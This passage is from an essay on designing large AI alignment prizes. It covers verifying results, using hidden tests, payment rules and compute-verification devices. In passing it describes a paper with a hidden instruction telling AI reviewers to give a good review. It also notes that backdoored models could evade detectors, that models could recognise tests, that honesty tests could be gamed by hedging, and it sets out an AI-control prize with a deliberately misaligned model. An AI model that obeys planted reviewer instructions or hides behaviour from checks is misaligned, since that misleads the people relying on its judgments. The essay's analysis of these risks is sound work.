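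A computer cannot settle what a problem written in English was meant to require. A critic's blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem specifically excludes. But Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the proof a "very important milestone".

A prize sponsor could avoid some of these disputes by writing the statement to be proved in Lean before the contest opens, so that entrants supply only the proof. The sponsor would need to check the statement carefully, because entrants would look for loopholes in it. Rethink Priorities recommends that someone highly sceptical of alignment prizes attack each question before launch.

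### Reviewing hundreds of papers at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. Its unreleased model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and people would have to check the rest.

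The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the mistakes, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found them in an internal audit.

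Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of the error rate, because hardly anyone had time to read the other papers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. A prize sponsor should ask for the same information. Suppose a model solves 350 of 4,000 problems, and 1% of its 3,650 failures look convincing enough to publish. About 37 of the 387 published papers would then be wrong, or nearly one in ten. If the same model had tried only 400 problems and solved 350, it would probably have produced no more than one convincing failure. Readers can't tell these cases apart if they see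 only the published papers.

Checking the papers took more organisation than producing them. On 15 October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians evaluate AI-assisted results and agree on standards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes the total as a mix of money and resources. Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million, according to statements in NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). The foundation will choose the recipients, partly through an open call for proposals.

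If all $15 million went to reviewing October's results, it would come to about $40,000 for each family, but the money also has to cover workshops, lectures and training in AI tools. The programme pays people to understand results that already exist, so it is not a prize. An alignment sponsor would still need something similar, and could copy the whole programme for 1.5% of a billion-dollar prize.

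That might not be enough if entrants used AI to write their entries. First Proof, a test of AI on research-level mathematics, needed 30 mathematicians for two days to referee answers to ten questions, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. That is about six days of expert time per question. At the same rate, 2,000 entries would take 12,000 days, or more than 50 years of one person's work. A sponsor could limit each team to one entry and ask for a deposit, refundable unless the entry was frivolous. Small teams could apply for a waiver of the deposit.

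### Hidden tests, replication and expert judgment

A hidden test suits the backdoor detector better than a proof does, because it measures what the detector does. It works only if entrants haven't seen the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to many of the problems and solutions before announcing a record score in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI withheld some problems for an independent check. A prize funded by a frontier developer would need a hidden test that the developer had never seen.

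Replication is the best way to verify the honesty recipe. If a second team trains its own models and gets the same result, luck and simple coding mistakes become less likely explanations. But both teams may use the same faulty test. If that test counts a model as honest whenever it sounds uncertain, the recipe could pass the test repeatedly by teaching models to hedge. The second team should therefore choose some of its own tests.

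Only people can judge whether a correct result is new and important. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner didn't know of a solution. A contest that checked the proofs but didn't search the literature could have paid for all ten.

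Expert judgment is also the easiest kind of verification to influence. Delaney warns that entrants may learn what a panel likes and optimise for it. He also suggests that advanced AI could eventually help to evaluate prizes, which would save scarce expert time, but entrants would try to influence AI judges too. Retraction Watch describes a paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, telling any AI reviewer to give it a good review. An AI reviewer may also be wrong when nobody has manipulated it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol called at least one of OpenAI's high-profile October results a serious hallucination. A mathematician would still have to check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was right.

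### Will the result hold for more capable systems?

None of these methods shows how an alignment technique will work on systems more capable than those tested. Suppose the detector finds all 300 backdoored models in a hidden test. A detector that misses 1% of such models would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰), so testers can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 1%, but only for models like the 300. A later model might store its backdoor in a form that the detector can't read, and testing another 3,000 current models would not reveal this.

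The theorem has the same problem, because a more capable debater may be better at finding the steps that its judge gets wrong. Replications of the honesty recipe on today's models could all succeed because those models can't yet tell when someone is testing them. The full account describes one model, and experts can only guess how much of it applies to the next.

A sponsor can get some evidence by asking for predictions. The recipe team could train models of four sizes, measure how often each lies, and register a prediction of the rate for a fifth model, ten times larger, before anyone trains it. A correct prediction would show that the team understood how its method's results change with model size, at least over that range. It would be weaker evidence about a model with a new architecture or a new ability to recognise tests.

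A prize can also create the gap between judge and system on purpose. Delaney gives an example from AI control, which tries to prevent a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Entrants would use a weak model to supervise a stronger one that researchers had deliberately misaligned. To win, the supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of malicious actions within a fixed computing budget. This resembles a future in which people supervise systems that outperform them, but a model misaligned by researchers may be easier to catch than one that became deceptive on its own.

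### Five payment rules

The next table applies five possible rules to the invented entries. The two-track rule requires stronger evidence on the confidential track because outsiders can keep checking entries on the open one. The last rule pays for any result the judges find convincing, minus a deduction for capability spillover.

| Rule | Debate theorem | Backdoor detector | Honesty recipe | Full account |
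|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only for publishable results | Paid | Unpaid | Paid | Unpaid |
| Pay only for verifiable results | Paid | Paid | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Require both | Paid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Open and confidential tracks | Paid, open | Paid, confidential | Paid in part, open | Unpaid until verified |
| Adjust payment for spillover | Paid in full | Paid in full | Paid nearly in full | Much reduced |

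**Paying only for results that are safe to publish** keeps the sponsor from spreading methods it knows are dangerous. It also lets the public find mistakes that a small panel would miss, which matters for entries that nobody can verify quickly, such as the honesty recipe.

Paying only for results that are safe to publish would give entrants a strong reason to understate hazards. A team whose recipe also made models better at programming could leave programming out of its tests. Another might publish a harmless half of its method to win the prize and sell the rest to a developer. The sponsor could run its own capability tests, but it would have to know which abilities to test. The rule would also favour methods that do nothing, since they are safe to publish, and would fail to reward the detector and much of the work on how safeguards fail.

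If the sponsor pays only for results it can verify, it is unlikely to spend a billion dollars on a persuasive mistake. Entrants also know in advance what they have to do.

If the prize paid for verifiable results, teams would choose small claims that are easy to check and describe them in grand terms. They might prove that debate works for a judge who never makes mistakes, then announce that they had solved oversight. Teams with a lot of computing power could also submit whatever passed after thousands of attempts. A verifiable result may be dangerous to publish, so this rule needs a separate policy on disclosure. The rule would fail to reward the recipe, the full account, and arguments that change researchers' minds about how hard alignment is, one of the benefits Karnofsky wanted from a prize.

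Requiring results to be both safe to publish and verifiable is the cheapest rule to run and the one a sponsor is least likely to regret. The sponsor doesn't have to guard secrets or defend a subjective decision, and a mistaken award would do little harm. A cautious sponsor might start with a small prize under this rule.

But only the theorem would qualify, and the money would draw researchers towards theory even if alignment needed other work more. Entrants could make almost any theorem provable by moving the difficult part into the assumptions. They could also claim the prize for a detector described in so little detail that it was safe to publish but nobody could use it.

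With an open track and a confidential one, the sponsor could reward the detector without teaching attackers to evade it. Judges should choose the track for each entry, because entrants may have self-interested reasons to prefer one. Academics would tend to understate risks so that they could publish. Companies might exaggerate risks so that they could be paid and still keep a trade secret, and a team with weak evidence might prefer the confidential track in the hope that fewer people would examine its work.

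The Yang–Mills proof suggests what can go wrong when part of a result is withheld. The physicists released the Lean code in November but at first held back the 1,147-page explanation, saying they were checking an important claim before distributing it. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups began using AI agents to write similar explanations. After public criticism, the physicists released theirs too. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, by the same critic, argues that because OpenAI had already announced the result, a month of secrecy had left misleading claims unchallenged.

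A formal proof that anyone can check may give away much of the method. A sponsor that wants to keep an alignment method confidential should also keep the code confidential and announce no more than the judges have confirmed. Even an announcement without details can encourage rivals. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it used its model on the Millennium Prize problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing to do so, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

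A confidential track would also exclude most researchers from part of their own field. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians warned of a similar two-tier system if companies do research with private models, according to *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express. An embargo with a fixed end date would limit this exclusion. The rule would still not cover unfinished ideas that are too risky to publish and too incomplete to verify.

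**Payment adjusted for spillover.** This is the only one of the five rules that rewards a team for reducing spillover while it is still designing its method. Let *P* be the full prize, and let *a* and *c* again be the months of safety work saved and the months of capability spillover. The sponsor could pay

P × (1 − c/a)

and nothing if *c* is greater than *a*. With a prize of $1 billion, *a* = 6 and *c* = 2, the winner would get about $667 million.

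However, persuading the assessors that *c* was one month instead of two would earn the team another $167 million. Nobody can measure *c* that accurately, so the formula would lead to expensive arguments about guesses. Three broad bands would better reflect this uncertainty. The sponsor would pay in full for low spillover, pay half for moderate spillover and refer results with high spillover to the confidential track. It could offer some of the money it deducts to any rival team that demonstrates a capability gain the winner left out.

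The rule could also encourage teams to damage their own methods. If a recipe improved programming, a team might add a step that cancelled the improvement, collect the full prize, and leave developers to remove the step. An honest team would have to choose between more money and a method that developers would be more eager to adopt. The detector would get full payment even though it would be useful to attackers, because that harm doesn't count as spillover. The full account might earn so little that nobody would attempt it.

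Delaying some of the money works better than reducing it, because the sponsor can learn what happened in the meantime. The sponsor might pay two-thirds of the prize after verification and the rest three years later, if the method still works on new models and nobody has found a serious hidden hazard. A commenter on Delaney's essay proposes a more radical version that would spend $1 billion on 100 awards of $10 million. Each of ten years would be judged by ten juries, one a year for a decade, and each jury would decide who had done most to make things go well in the year being judged. Later juries would know much more about side effects, though they might mistake luck for good judgment.

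Delayed payment is hard on teams that need money now. Delaney thinks paying later suits sponsors whose investments are growing quickly, but another commenter points out that entrants who expect the same returns will value a later payment less. Grants for promising teams would help, as would a first payment large enough to cover their costs.

### Prizes for compute verification

A sponsor could avoid many of these problems by rewarding something other than alignment. Delaney thinks the most promising subject for an AI safety prize is compute verification, or checking what AI chips are doing without trusting their owner. He mentions a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to fit data centres with devices that let them run finished models but not train new ones.

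Engineers can specify such a device in detail. To invent an example, it might have to cost less than $2,000 per server, let the server run models at 95% of its normal speed, and prevent training for three months while skilled testers who knew its full design tried to defeat it. The sponsor could pay for a working prototype or make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a set number of products that meet the specification. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 devices. Either approach resembles the longitude reward more than a prize for solving alignment does, and Rethink Priorities notes that successful prizes have often had engineering goals with clear criteria for winning.

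Compute verification would improve the safety margin by delaying dangerous systems. If countries used the devices to enforce an agreement that delayed those systems by a year, the margin would grow by a year even if alignment research went no faster. But the devices would delay nothing by themselves, since a sponsor could buy all 500,000 and find that no data centre would install them.

The specification would also be harder to write than it looks, because training and running a model overlap. For example, a company doing reinforcement learning could have a model generate answers in a restricted data centre, then use the scores those answers receive to adjust the model elsewhere. The device would pass its test but slow training much less than the sponsor intended. To prevent this, the sponsor would have to decide which uses of a finished model count as training and find a way to detect them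 without blocking ordinary customers.

Publishing the design would probably cause little capability spillover, since the device is meant to restrict what a computer can do. It might help people evade the restriction, though, and replacing faulty hardware in thousands of buildings would be slow. Kerckhoffs's principle is easier to apply here than to an AI model, because a device can hold a secret key that its maker can change. The sponsor could publish the design after the testers had failed to break it, and pay anyone who later found a flaw.

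Compute verification deserves its own prize. The prize should start by paying for a prototype, which would cost far less than half a million devices. The sponsor shouldn't commit to buying devices in bulk until some data-centre owners or governments have agreed to use them. It also shouldn't call the award an alignment prize, because even a device that worked perfectly wouldn't show whether any model was honest.
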